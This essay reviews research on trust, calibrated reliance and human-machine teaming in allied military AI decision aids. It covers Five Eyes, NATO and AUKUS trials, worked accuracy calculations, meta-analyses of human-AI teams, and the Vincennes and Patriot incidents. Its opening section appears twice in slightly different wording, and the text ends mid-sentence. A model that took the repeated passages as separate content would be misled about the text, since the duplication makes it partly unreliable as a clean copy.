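# Trust, responsible AI and human-machine teams in multinational military AI research

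## What trust in a military decision aid means

A military decision aid is a computer system that gives advice, options or assessments to a person, who makes the decision. Armed forces use or test such aids to identify targets, set priorities for medical care, route supplies and draft courses of action, which are proposed plans that set out who does what, with which means and when. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites press reports that US Central Command made extensive use of one such aid, the Maven Smart System, to speed up targeting in the war against Iran. Research on trust in these systems focuses on whether people follow the advice when it is right and set it aside when it is wrong.

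An officer on an air-defence watch might have ten seconds to accept or reject an AI's label of an aircraft as hostile. Kahn and colleagues tested people on a similar task. Participants had ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice and could keep or change their answer.

The officer's trust is the attitude she brings to those ten seconds, shaped by her training, her colleagues' stories and the system's record last week. The system's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs this task under the conditions of use, including the weather and the type of aircraft. Her reliance is what she does with the system's advice, whether she accepts the label, checks it, changes it or overrules it.

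People who work on military AI often confuse trust with trustworthiness. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a study of US military research, found that much defence work tries to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and robustness. Strictly, an engineer can only build trustworthiness into a system, along with signs that might help a user recognise it. Trust forms in the user, and may not follow even if the system is trustworthy.

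The definition of trust that most of this research starts from comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of studies of how people use automated equipment. Trust, for them, is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Both conditions matter. If the officer could look out of a window and see the aircraft's markings, she would have no need to trust the label. And if nothing bad could follow from a mistake, her willingness to accept it would tell an observer little about trust. (A survey respondent who misidentifies a picture of an aircraft is not vulnerable in anything like the way she is.)

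Lee and See deliberately define trust as an attitude. Other researchers had defined it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so, but those definitions skip the steps between an attitude and an act. In the account Lee and See adopt from social psychology, beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. So the officer may trust the aid and still reject its label, because she is more confident in her own judgement or doesn't have time to call up the aid's reasoning. She may also think poorly of the system but accept its label because her radar picture has failed and she has no other information.

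An experiment by Kahn and colleagues suggests this gap exists. They compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public of similar age and education. The two groups scored almost the same on a questionnaire about trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the public changed their answers after advice more than one and a half times as often as the cadets. This is limited evidence, because the questionnaire was about AI in general and not about the aid they were using.

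## What trust in a military decision aid means

A military decision aid is a computer system that gives advice, options or assessments to the person who makes the decision. Armed forces use or test such aids to identify targets, set priorities for medical care, route supplies and draft courses of action, which are proposed plans that set out who does what, with which means and when. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites press reports that US Central Command extensively used one such aid, the Maven Smart System, to speed up targeting in the war against Iran. Research on trust in these systems focuses fairly narrowly on whether people follow the advice when it is right and set it aside when it is wrong.

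An air-defence officer might have ten seconds to accept or reject an AI's labelling of an aircraft as hostile. Kahn and colleagues built an experiment around a similar task. Participants had ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice and could keep or change their answer.

The officer's trust is the attitude she brings to those ten seconds, shaped by her training, her colleagues' stories and the system's record last week. The system's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs under the conditions of use, here its success rate at this task, in this weather, against these aircraft. Her reliance is what she does with the system's advice, whether she accepts, checks, changes or overrules the label.

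People who work on military AI often confuse trust with trustworthiness. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a study of US military research, found that much defence work tries to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and robustness. Strictly, an engineer can only build trustworthiness into a system, along with signs that might help a user recognise it. Trust forms in the user, and a trustworthy system may or may not produce it.

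Much of this research takes its definition of trust from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of work on how people use automated equipment. Trust, for them, is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Both conditions matter. If the officer could look out of a window and see the aircraft's markings, she would have no need to trust the label. And if nothing bad could follow from a mistake, her willingness to accept it would tell an observer little about trust. (A survey respondent who misidentifies a picture of an aircraft is not vulnerable in anything like the way she is.)

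Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas other researchers had defined it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the resulting state of vulnerability. They chose the word because other factors come between an attitude and an act. In the account they adopt from social psychology, beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. So the officer may trust the aid and still reject its label, because she has more confidence in her own eyes or too little time to consult the aid properly. She may also think poorly of the system but accept its label because her other sensors have failed and she has no other information.

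The experiment by Kahn and colleagues hints at this gap. They compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public of similar age and education. The two groups scored almost the same on a questionnaire about trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the public changed their answers after advice more than one and a half times as often as the cadets. This is only a hint, because the questionnaire measured trust in AI in general, not in the aid they were using. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% right in the practice rounds against 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers.

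### Calibrated reliance and its failures

Reliance is calibrated when the user relies on advice that is right and does not rely on advice that is wrong. Many papers call this appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, uses a definition that requires the person to be able to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. An officer who accepts every label from a system that happens to be right all morning does not meet this definition. She is only complying, and her good results don't show what she would do with a wrong label.

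Lee and See call trust, as an attitude, calibrated when it matches what the system can do. More trust than that is overtrust, and less is distrust. They add that trust can be too coarse. A user's trust may barely change when the system's performance changes a lot, or it may cover the whole system when one function works well and another does not. Our officer might do well to trust the aid on large aircraft in clear conditions and doubt it on small ones in clutter. But calibrated trust does not guarantee calibrated reliance, because she can know that the aid is right nine times in ten without knowing whether it is right this time.

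Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can follow it or not, which gives four possible outcomes. Kahn and colleagues label them roughly as follows.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user follows it** | Correct use | Automation bias |
| **The user rejects it** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which the user misses a problem because the system did not report it. These errors do not fit in the table because there is no advice to follow or reject. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study that tested 25 pilots for both errors of omission and errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice. All the pilots shut down an engine after an alert that it was on fire, although the other engine readings were normal. When the researchers arranged for wrong data, such as a wrong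 altitude clearance, to enter the system without any warning, the pilots often failed to notice. For the air-defence officer, an error of omission would be missing a hostile aircraft that the aid never marked, in a part of the screen she had stopped watching.

Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an algorithm's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Much of the policy debate about military AI focuses on the opposite problem, people believing the machine too readily.

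*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion as discarding an algorithm despite evidence in its favour. These definitions describe habits, but the table scores single decisions, and this mismatch affects how to read almost every result in the field. Suppose the officer follows an aid that is right 95 times in 100, has no means of checking it, and meets one of the five errors. By the table she has shown automation bias, yet it is hard to say what she should have done differently. Similarly, someone who rejects correct advice from a system with no track record is not necessarily showing algorithm aversion. He may have been sure of his first answer, as Kahn and colleagues concede about their own participants. Their partial remedy was to count only the easier rounds, in which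 a participant could check the advice against the picture. That seems right, because an error is the best evidence about the user when the user had some way to catch it.

### Why more trust is the wrong goal

More trust in a decision aid can lead to worse decisions, which matters for programmes that may be tempted to raise trust so that soldiers will use AI. In an invented example, an officer working alone classifies 80 of 100 aircraft correctly, the aid classifies 60 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree about 44 aircraft, of which she is right about 32 and the aid about 12. If she defers to the aid in half of these cases, without regard to who is right, her total falls to 70. If she always defers, it falls to 60. Any increase in trust that makes her defer more often indiscriminately therefore makes the result worse.

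If the aid instead gets 95 right, it and the officer disagree about 23 aircraft, and the aid is right about 19 of them. An officer who always accepts its answer also gets 95 right. Accepting answers indiscriminately moves the result towards the aid's accuracy, so it helps only when the aid is more accurate than the person. An officer who could always tell which of them was right would get 99 right with the better aid and 92 with the poorer one. That 92 is close to the 95 that an officer gets by always accepting the better aid's answer.

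The sum simplifies real cases by treating all mistakes alike, although shooting down an airliner and letting a bomber through are different disasters. Ten seconds may also be too little time to discriminate. The mistakes may be related too. If the same hidden wing tip fools both the officer and the aid, they will seldom disagree, so good judgement about which to trust will have few chances to help. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that calibrating trust does not matter when the performance of the person and the machine is highly correlated, and that some studies have found that calibrated trust alone did not improve performance. It also notes that relying on an aid that is worse than the user can be justified because it can free her attention for something more important.

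High initial trust is also fragile. In *Trusting machine intelligence*, an article from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Mayer (2023) observes that people tend to expect machines to work perfectly and, when errors appear, often trust them less than they deserve. A briefing that oversells an aid may therefore produce automation bias at first and algorithm aversion once users see the aid make errors.

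### Teams, aids and weapons

A human-machine team is the user, the interface and the AI working on one task. Its joint performance is the quality and speed of its final decisions, which the scores out of 100 above measure crudely. Konaev and colleagues accept that today's systems are largely tools rather than true teammates, and some of the researchers Mayer cites reserve the term "machine teammate" for an agent that fills a role a person would otherwise have to fill. An officer and a label on a screen are a team only in a looser sense, but that sense is still useful because the officer's decision depends on what she knows, what the screen shows her and what the AI got right, and a fault in any of them can spoil it.

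A decision aid produces advice, and in principle nothing follows until someone acts on it. An autonomous vehicle or weapon carries on if the person does nothing, so the user of an autonomous supply truck, for example, relies on it by leaving it alone. Konaev and colleagues summarise evidence that trust develops differently towards robots and towards software embedded in other equipment, so findings about one may not hold for the other. Mayer treats AI that filters and combines sensor data before anyone sees it as a further category. Its users may not realise how much it has shaped the information they are judging, which makes it rather hard to rely on the system deliberately.

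On 2 April 2003, in Iraq, an American Patriot missile-defence system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and raised a false alarm. According to Konaev and colleagues, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready". Because the system was in automatic engagement mode, the order led within seconds to a launch that killed the pilot. The Patriot had worked as a decision aid until the order and worked as an autonomous weapon after it. Investigators partly blamed the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", but Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures in an organisation that defaulted to the automated settings. Better-calibrated trust or a different default might have helped.

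Investigators made the same criticism of an earlier Patriot engagement, which destroyed a British Tornado, and that loss shows why trust in these systems matters to alliances. In a coalition, a soldier may have to act on advice from another nation's system, or live with the consequences when others do. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish trust based on experience from confidence based on tests and institutions. A soldier using an ally's system for the first time can rely only on confidence, and may not have seen the tests. The National Academies report adds that trusting another team means understanding both what its AI can do and how the AI influences that team. Mayer warns that calibration achieved with one nation's personnel may not carry over to people from another culture, and Konaev and colleagues fear that uneven trust among allies could damage coordination in NATO. The size of the national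 differences is much less clear. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of respondents in China and 25% in the United States said they trusted AI, but also a study of attitudes to robots in which the Americans were the most positive.

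## Which allied programmes study trust, and how the work is organised

Defence ministries and their laboratories run most multinational tests of military AI through a handful of joint programmes. Many of these programmes use the word "trusted", but fewer have measured anything about users. A trial provides evidence about trust if the researchers recorded what users thought of the system, and about reliance if they recorded what users did with its advice. If they recorded only how often a sensor found its target, or how a vehicle coped with jamming, the trial provides evidence about trustworthiness.

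### The Five Eyes group

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US have worked together on defence research for almost 70 years, for most of that time as The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP). The group is now called Five Eyes science and technology. Each nation appoints a principal, who sets broad direction. The work happens in national projects, which specialist groups and technical panels bring together, and the group has no large laboratory of its own. *Five Eyes science and technology*, a page from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, reports that more than 2,000 scientists take part in hundreds of activities. The principals meet once a year, and Dstl hosted the September 2025 meeting, which had nearly 40 delegates.

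The group occasionally combines many of these projects into one large trial, which it calls a strategic challenge. Two of these challenges are relevant to trust, and both ended at HMAS Creswell, an Australian naval base at Jervis Bay.

The earlier programme, the Autonomy Strategic Challenge, measured users. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara et al., 2019) describes its final event in November 2018. More than 100 scientists from the five nations tested AIM, a control station that lets one person direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. AIM includes a decision aid. One component recommends where to search, based on intelligence reports and simulations of how a threat might behave. Another is a talking avatar that briefs the operator and, on request, explains a recommendation or where its information came from.

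The researchers ran two kinds of trial with seven military experts from Australia, the UK, the US and Canada. In six live trials, which covered smuggling, the protection of a unit and an attack on a base, an operator who already knew AIM sat at the controls while the experts watched, commented and rated the system. In seven simulated trials, the experts took the controls themselves for an hour and had 35 tasks to complete. The researchers timed the experts' responses to intruders and to questions from a commander, checked how much of the mission they completed, and collected ratings of workload, trust and "calibrated trust".

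Operators completed more than 92% of the mission on average and answered the commander's questions with over 95% accuracy. They took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder. One operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles at once, six of them real. Workload was acceptable, although operators dropped some less important tasks. Pongracic and colleagues report only that trust ratings "varied somewhat", probably because the system was immature or the experts did not fully understand it.

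This evidence about joint performance is useful, but nobody reports a comparison with operators working without AIM, which is a large gap. All seven experts thought AIM could shorten response times, but the measured time of 100 seconds cannot confirm this without a corresponding time for operators working without it.

The evidence about trust is much weaker. In the live trials, the experts watched someone else operate the system and had little at stake, so their ratings do not measure trust as Lee and See define it. The simulated trials come closer because the experts had to use the recommendations. But the listed measures do not include how often they followed a bad recommendation or rejected a good one, so the experts could have produced good scores simply by complying. One expert seems to have seen this difficulty, and remarked that users would need more time with the system to build trust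 and learn its "nuances".

The AI Strategic Challenge of 2023 was larger. According to DSTG's *AI technology rises to the challenge* (2024), an article from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, more than 150 scientists from the five nations took part, in five experimental streams. DSTG names four subjects:

- detecting and identifying objects on equipment close to the fighting
- sharing battlefield resources
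- helping soldiers on foot understand what is around them
- adversarial AI, which concerns attempts to deceive or disrupt AI systems.

Chris Shanahan, who directed the experiments, said the aim was to find "strengths and weaknesses in the technology" by putting the AI under stress in realistic missions. This is a sensible test of trustworthiness, because a system that works only when nobody is attacking it isn't ready for anyone to rely on.

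DSTG's article also lists trust and responsible AI among the issues that the challenge addressed, but gives no results for either. It mentions that members of the Australian navy, army and air force encountered the systems. The stream for soldiers on foot is the most natural place to study reliance, since a soldier who is told that a building is empty must decide whether to believe it. The scientists may have recorded those decisions, but the article does not include them. It describes a technology demonstration at which trust was discussed.

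### NATO's panels

NATO's Science and Technology Organization works in a similar way with more countries. Its panels bring national experts together in task groups, usually for about three years, and each country pays for its share of the work. One of these panels, Human Factors and Medicine (HFM), numbers its activities.

HFM-300 was a symposium on human-autonomy teaming, held in Portsmouth in 2018. Human-autonomy teaming is the usual NATO term for people working with systems that can act partly on their own, including robots, vehicles and decision aids. A symposium collects studies that its speakers carried out elsewhere, so any evidence that a design improves trust is in a particular paper in the proceedings, and that paper should be cited rather than HFM-300 itself. Each paper needs to be judged by who its users were and what they did.

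NATO task groups on related subjects were active in 2025 and 2026. Their main contribution is probably to research methods. If researchers in a dozen countries agree on what to ask users and when, their national experiments become easier to compare, even if they never run a trial together. A task group's existence shows only that several governments thought a question worth some of their experts' time. Any findings will appear in the group's report or in papers that its members publish separately.

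### The AUKUS trials

AUKUS is the security partnership between Australia, the UK and the US, best known for its plan for nuclear-powered submarines. A second strand covers other advanced technology, including AI. Its first trial of AI and autonomy took place at Upavon in southern England in April 2023. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries searched for military targets together, and the teams exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were flying. The trial showed that one country's model could run on another's equipment, which is an achievement for networks and software, but it did not test whether operators believed the model when it was right.

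The next trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), exposed robotic vehicles to the kind of interference an enemy might use. Shane Canney, a senior scientist at the Australian Department of Defence, said that understanding how the vehicles react helps engineers improve them "to overcome such attacks", and spoke of getting "trusted robotic capabilities" to troops (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). The department also quoted an American official whose title was Principal Director for Trusted Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

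In all these phrases, "trusted" means something like "robust enough to use". The trial may well have justified that description for some of the vehicles. The researchers could have studied trust with fairly little extra work by also recording when operators took back control and whether the vehicle was failing at that moment. An operator who takes over from a vehicle that is working well makes the same kind of mistake as an officer who rejects a correct label.

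Governments disclosed a more recent AUKUS trial in September 2026. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Excalibur, a British-built uncrewed submarine, fired an American heavyweight torpedo in UK waters. Officials said neither country had previously launched a torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel. The account of the trial includes nothing about trust.

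The same pattern holds outside AUKUS. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land sea and air* describes five days at Portland Harbour in 2025, when British scientists and military personnel worked with international partners on software that detects and recognises targets. They recorded infrared and radar data from ships, ground vehicles and aircraft. Engineers need such recordings to train the software and to find out how often it is wrong. An experiment on reliance also needs that error rate, to establish which of the users' decisions were mistakes, but it has to record those decisions as well.

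### Two agreements between governments

In September 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence, the Canadian Department of National Defence and DARPA, the US agency that funds high-risk military research, agreed to do research together. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK, US and Canada to collaborate on cybersecurity and AI research* lists the fields as AI, cyber, resilient systems and technologies for the "information domain". The subjects include human-AI teaming and trustworthy AI. Few other agreements between allied governments mention issues that concern the people who use AI.

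An agreement of this kind is a framework for projects, and the experiments happen in those projects. DARPA (2024) says that the partners want to draw on each other's programmes and avoid duplicating work. The project it describes as already under way, Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE), trains AI agents for computer security. CASTLE can test how well an agent performs on a network, but testing whether a human analyst relies on the agent sensibly would take a further experiment.

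Some allied experiments observe how people respond to AI. In a casualty care trial under DARPA's In the Moment programme, Dstl had participants decide whether to delegate to an AI "medic". In its DASH experiments, the US Air Force gave AI advice to people planning a battle. These experiments were designed separately, and they provide more evidence about trust than any of the agreements.

The newest arrangement is the partnership on AI and autonomy that the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 22 September 2026. It links the UK's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the US Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, gives the purpose as speeding "the delivery of trusted, interoperable capabilities that enhance deterrence", but does not define "trusted". Business Quarter notes that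 the government has not published a detailed timetable, budget or list of projects, so there is no trial to assess yet.

The British half of the partnership has a budget. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* says that the taskforce, announced in June 2026, received £100 million and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff. Its first tasks include processing intelligence and using AI in military planning, according to the ministry's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. These uses are decision aids, and a planner who receives a proposed course of action must judge how far to trust it, which is the problem this research studies. But the taskforce's job is to deliver systems quickly, and it could easily leave out proper experiments on reliance, which take time and need trained users whom commanders would rather have elsewhere.

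The two governments may also disagree about what would make a system trusted. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that Burnham used the same visit to the United Nations to press for global AI rules through the G20, an idea that President Trump rejects. A commentary on the partnership in War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, urged the UK to make testing mandatory and to be open about how it uses military AI. It also observed that the effectiveness of keeping a "human in the loop" is under-reported in military settings. Much of what the public knows comes from the press, such as reports that officers in Gaza spent 20 seconds reviewing a target that an algorithm had identified. Such reports are worrying, but the review time alone does not show how much the officers relied on the algorithm. Judging the review would also require knowing how often the algorithm was wrong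 and how many of its errors the officers caught.

### What several nations add

The clearest benefit of nations working together is that more users can take part in experiments. Specialists such as air-defence officers are scarce and busy, so a single nation may be able to spare only a few. Suppose seven take part in an experiment, each receives one piece of wrong advice, and about half of all such officers would follow it. The result from seven people can easily miss the true figure by 37 percentage points in either direction. With seven from each of the five nations, 35 in all, the margin shrinks to about 17 points. Giving each officer more decisions also helps, but less than adding officers, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

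Pooling people in this way assumes that the nations are alike, and Mayer's warning about culture gives a reason to doubt it. A multinational trial large enough to estimate how allied officers behave on average may still be far too small to show whether officers from different nations behave differently. For example, a comparison between seven British officers and seven Canadians would have a margin of error of more than 50 points, so it could miss almost any real difference. The seven experts at Jervis Bay, who came from four countries, were too few to reveal anything about national differences.

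Another reason to work with allies is to get more data. DND/CAF's *Line of Effort 5*, the partnerships chapter in the AI strategy of Canada's defence department and armed forces, says Canada should pursue shared data, jointly developed frameworks and trials with others. So far, however, governments have been keenest to share battlefield data. War on the Rocks describes an August 2026 deal that lets the UK train military AI on data from the war in Ukraine. Such data could make decision aids more accurate, but it would show how people use them only if the records also include the advice operators received and what they did next.

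Shared methods may matter most in the long run. AIM's 22 components came from 14 organisations, and engineers had to fit them together before anyone could test the result. Shared methods would similarly let laboratories combine their research results. If one laboratory asks about trust before a mission and another asks afterwards, or if one counts an unanswered alert as a rejection and another leaves it out, they cannot combine their results, however many officers they test.

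### Secrecy and slow sharing

Working with allies also slows research. Another report from the National Academies, on research for the US intelligence agencies, found that American export-control law had hindered Five Eyes research. The law did not distinguish allies from adversaries unless the US had a treaty with the country. Even when officials granted a licence, the delay could be a serious problem for fast-moving work. Paperwork and small travel budgets also kept American experts from meeting their foreign colleagues. A US exemption introduced in 2024 eased the rules for Britain and Australia, but it excludes a list of sensitive technologies.

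DefenseScoop's *New legislation seeks to help Five Eyes alliance jointly accelerate artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a 2023 bill in the US Congress that would have set up a Five Eyes working group to test ways of making AI systems work together. Each country would have kept control, under its own export laws, of the knowledge and technical data it produced in the group's projects. This would protect a smaller ally from losing control of its own results, but it could also subject a joint dataset to five sets of rules, the strictest of which might well determine what outsiders can see.

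The most useful results from experiments on reliance are also the most sensitive. A table showing the conditions in which officers accept wrong labels would help a designer improve the screen, but it would also help an enemy decide how to fly to exploit those mistakes. Governments therefore have a fair reason to keep such results secret. However, they can give the same reason for withholding a disappointing result, and outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart.

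What is open to outside checking therefore varies a good deal.

| Activity | What the researchers measured | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy Strategic Challenge, 2018 | Mission results and the ratings of seven experts | Averages and selected comments, but no trust scores |
| AI Strategic Challenge, 2023 | AI systems under stress | The aims and most of the subjects, but no results for users |
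| NATO's HFM-300 symposium, 2018 | Different things in each paper | The methods and results in the published papers |
| AUKUS trials at Upavon and TORVICE, 2023 | Target detection, exchange of models, vehicles under attack | Mainly official descriptions |
| UK-US-Canada agreement, 2024 | Depends on the project | The agreed subjects, and whatever each project publishes |
| UK-US partnership, 2026 | Nothing announced so far | The two organisations and their stated aims |

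None of the four trials in this table has public figures for how often users followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. The 2018 challenge comes closest, because it had the experts operate the system and reported how well they did.

Researchers can get around the secrecy by using a task that contains no secrets. Kahn and colleagues could publish their results on West Point cadets because the cadets were judging pictures and not the output of a real radar. Such tasks are less realistic, so an allied laboratory that wants to know how officers behave with the real system will still have to test them on it, probably in secret.

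## Why the user, the interface and the AI are assessed together

The accuracy of a human-machine team depends on how often the advice is right, and on how well users decide after right advice and after wrong advice. For decisions that have a correct answer, these quantities combine as follows:

joint accuracy = P(advice right) × P(final decision right given right advice) + P(advice wrong) × P(final decision right given wrong advice)

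P stands for probability. Running an AI on recorded data in a laboratory measures how often its advice is right or wrong, but not the two "given" terms, because nobody makes a decision in the test.

Suppose an air force must choose between two aids that label aircraft as friendly or hostile. All the numbers are invented.

| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 95% | 88% |
| Users decide correctly when the advice is right | 95% | 95% |
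| Users decide correctly when the advice is wrong | 10% | 70% |
| Joint accuracy | 90.75% | 92% |

Over 10,000 aircraft, aid A gives correct advice 9,500 times, and its users then decide correctly 9,025 times. They also catch 50 of its 500 errors, for a total of 9,075 correct decisions. Aid B gives correct advice 8,800 times, and its users then decide correctly 8,360 times. They also catch 840 of its 1,200 errors, for a total of 9,200 correct decisions, which is 125 more than with aid A even though aid B is less accurate.

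The result would hold even if the numbers were somewhat different. Aid A would match aid B only if its users caught 35% of its errors instead of 10%, or if aid B's accuracy fell to 83%.

A team scores higher than its AI alone only if users correct more wrong labels than they change from right to wrong. Aid B's users correct 840 wrong labels and change 440 right ones, so they improve on the aid. Aid A's users correct only 50 and change 475, so they lower its score. With nobody checking it, aid A would score 95%, which is higher than either team's score.

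The users' two rates depend on the AI and the interface as well as on the users, so they can't be measured once and then combined with the accuracy of each new AI. An officer who has seen a hundred right labels in a row may stop checking, so an upgrade from 88% to 95% accuracy could reduce the share of errors she catches. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. The National Academies report notes that people may distrust an AI that performs well, because it draws on more information than they can see and reaches a conclusion that conflicts with theirs. An interface that leaves out that information can lead users to reject right advice.

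Like the earlier calculations about the air-defence officer, the formula gives all errors the same weight. It also leaves out speed. Planning problems seldom have a single correct answer, so researchers who study planning have to replace the probabilities with average quality scores, but the reasoning stays the same.

### Teams compared with people and AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers compared results across different tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the spread in individual results.

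Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, teams outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe is close to a real version of aids A and B. It used the same interface and pool of participants for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. A test of the AI alone would have given 73% both times and would not have shown that one team would score 21 points higher than the other.

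Researchers have suggested that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to believe it. This is plausible because, in more than 95% of the systems in the pooled experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. It remains a hypothesis because the experiments were not designed to test it.

The averages are a poor guide to how any particular military AI aid would perform, because results varied enormously between experiments and the participants included doctors, students and people paid to do small tasks online. Comparing the team with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI, also puts teams at a slight disadvantage, because the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance. That bias would matter most where people and AI scored similarly, and it seems unlikely to account for a gap of 0.54.

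In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI, which produces text or images. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody caught. Still, the pattern was the same as in the earlier review, even though the systems were newer and almost none of the papers overlapped.

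Only 171 of those 1,955 results, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show that people did better with help, but not whether the team was less accurate than the AI alone. Military trials can provide even fewer measurements. The 2018 AIM trial at Jervis Bay reported no scores for the operators alone or the software alone.

### The same AI on two displays

To isolate the effect of the interface, an experimenter has to keep the AI fixed and change what the user sees. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 32 people in a two-floor university building. Participants had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines would provide a coffee soonest, given the walking distance and the queue. They wore an augmented-reality headset,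 which adds computer images to the wearer's view of the real world. In some rounds the headset showed a flat map of the building. In others it showed the machines and life-size figures of the people queuing, as if the walls were transparent.

A simulated AI suggested a machine in half the rounds. Of every eight suggestions, five were the best choice, two were middling and one was the worst. With half marks for a middling choice, the AI scored 0.75 on each display.

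With the AI's help, participants had a median score of 0.88 on the map and 0.70 with the X-ray view, so the team scored higher than the AI alone on the map but lower with the X-ray view. Participants without any AI showed a similar gap, scoring 0.88 and 0.66, so most of the difference between the displays comes from the X-ray view being harder to use.

The better evidence about reliance comes from splitting the rounds by whether the AI was right. When its suggestion was right, participants using the X-ray view scored 0.20 higher than they did unaided, and when it was wrong, they scored 0.16 lower. On the map, neither difference was statistically significant. Participants accepted on average 1.41 of the three poor suggestions in each block with the X-ray view, against 0.72 on the map. Liu and colleagues emphasise this over-reliance, but participants also wrongly rejected about twice as many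 suggestions with the X-ray view (1.63 against 0.84). The X-ray view seems to have made people worse at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more trusting.

Interviews suggest why. With the map, 22 of the 32 participants preferred to make their own choice first and then consult the AI. With the X-ray view, they often started with the AI's suggestion, because figures in a queue hid one another and a machine behind a wall looked close even when the route to it was long. They were about equally confident with both displays, so asking about their confidence would not have revealed the problem.

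In the map results, participants scored 0.88 both with and without the AI, so its advice apparently added nothing to their accuracy. Evaluators need the user's unaided score to see this, because comparing the team only with the AI, which scored 0.75, would make the teamwork look successful.

The participants were young volunteers choosing coffee machines for a bonus of 20 cents per correct answer. A soldier with months of practice might read the X-ray view far better. Participants were also better at pointing to where their chosen machine was when they used the X-ray view, which the main score did not measure. That might help a soldier who must run to an exit more than one who only has to name it.

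### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

The *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew overruled a correct identification by Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify aircraft types, and that people had to do this.

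Aegis had accurate data. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet and sending a civilian identification code, although military aircraft can send such codes too. But the crew told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed as it approached.

The F-14 report probably began with a poorly designed control. Warships use a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which interrogates an aircraft and displays its coded reply. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military flights, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection followed the aircraft across his screen, but the zone from which the equipment accepted replies stayed over the airfield until someone moved it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground could therefore have supplied the code that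 he attributed to the airliner.

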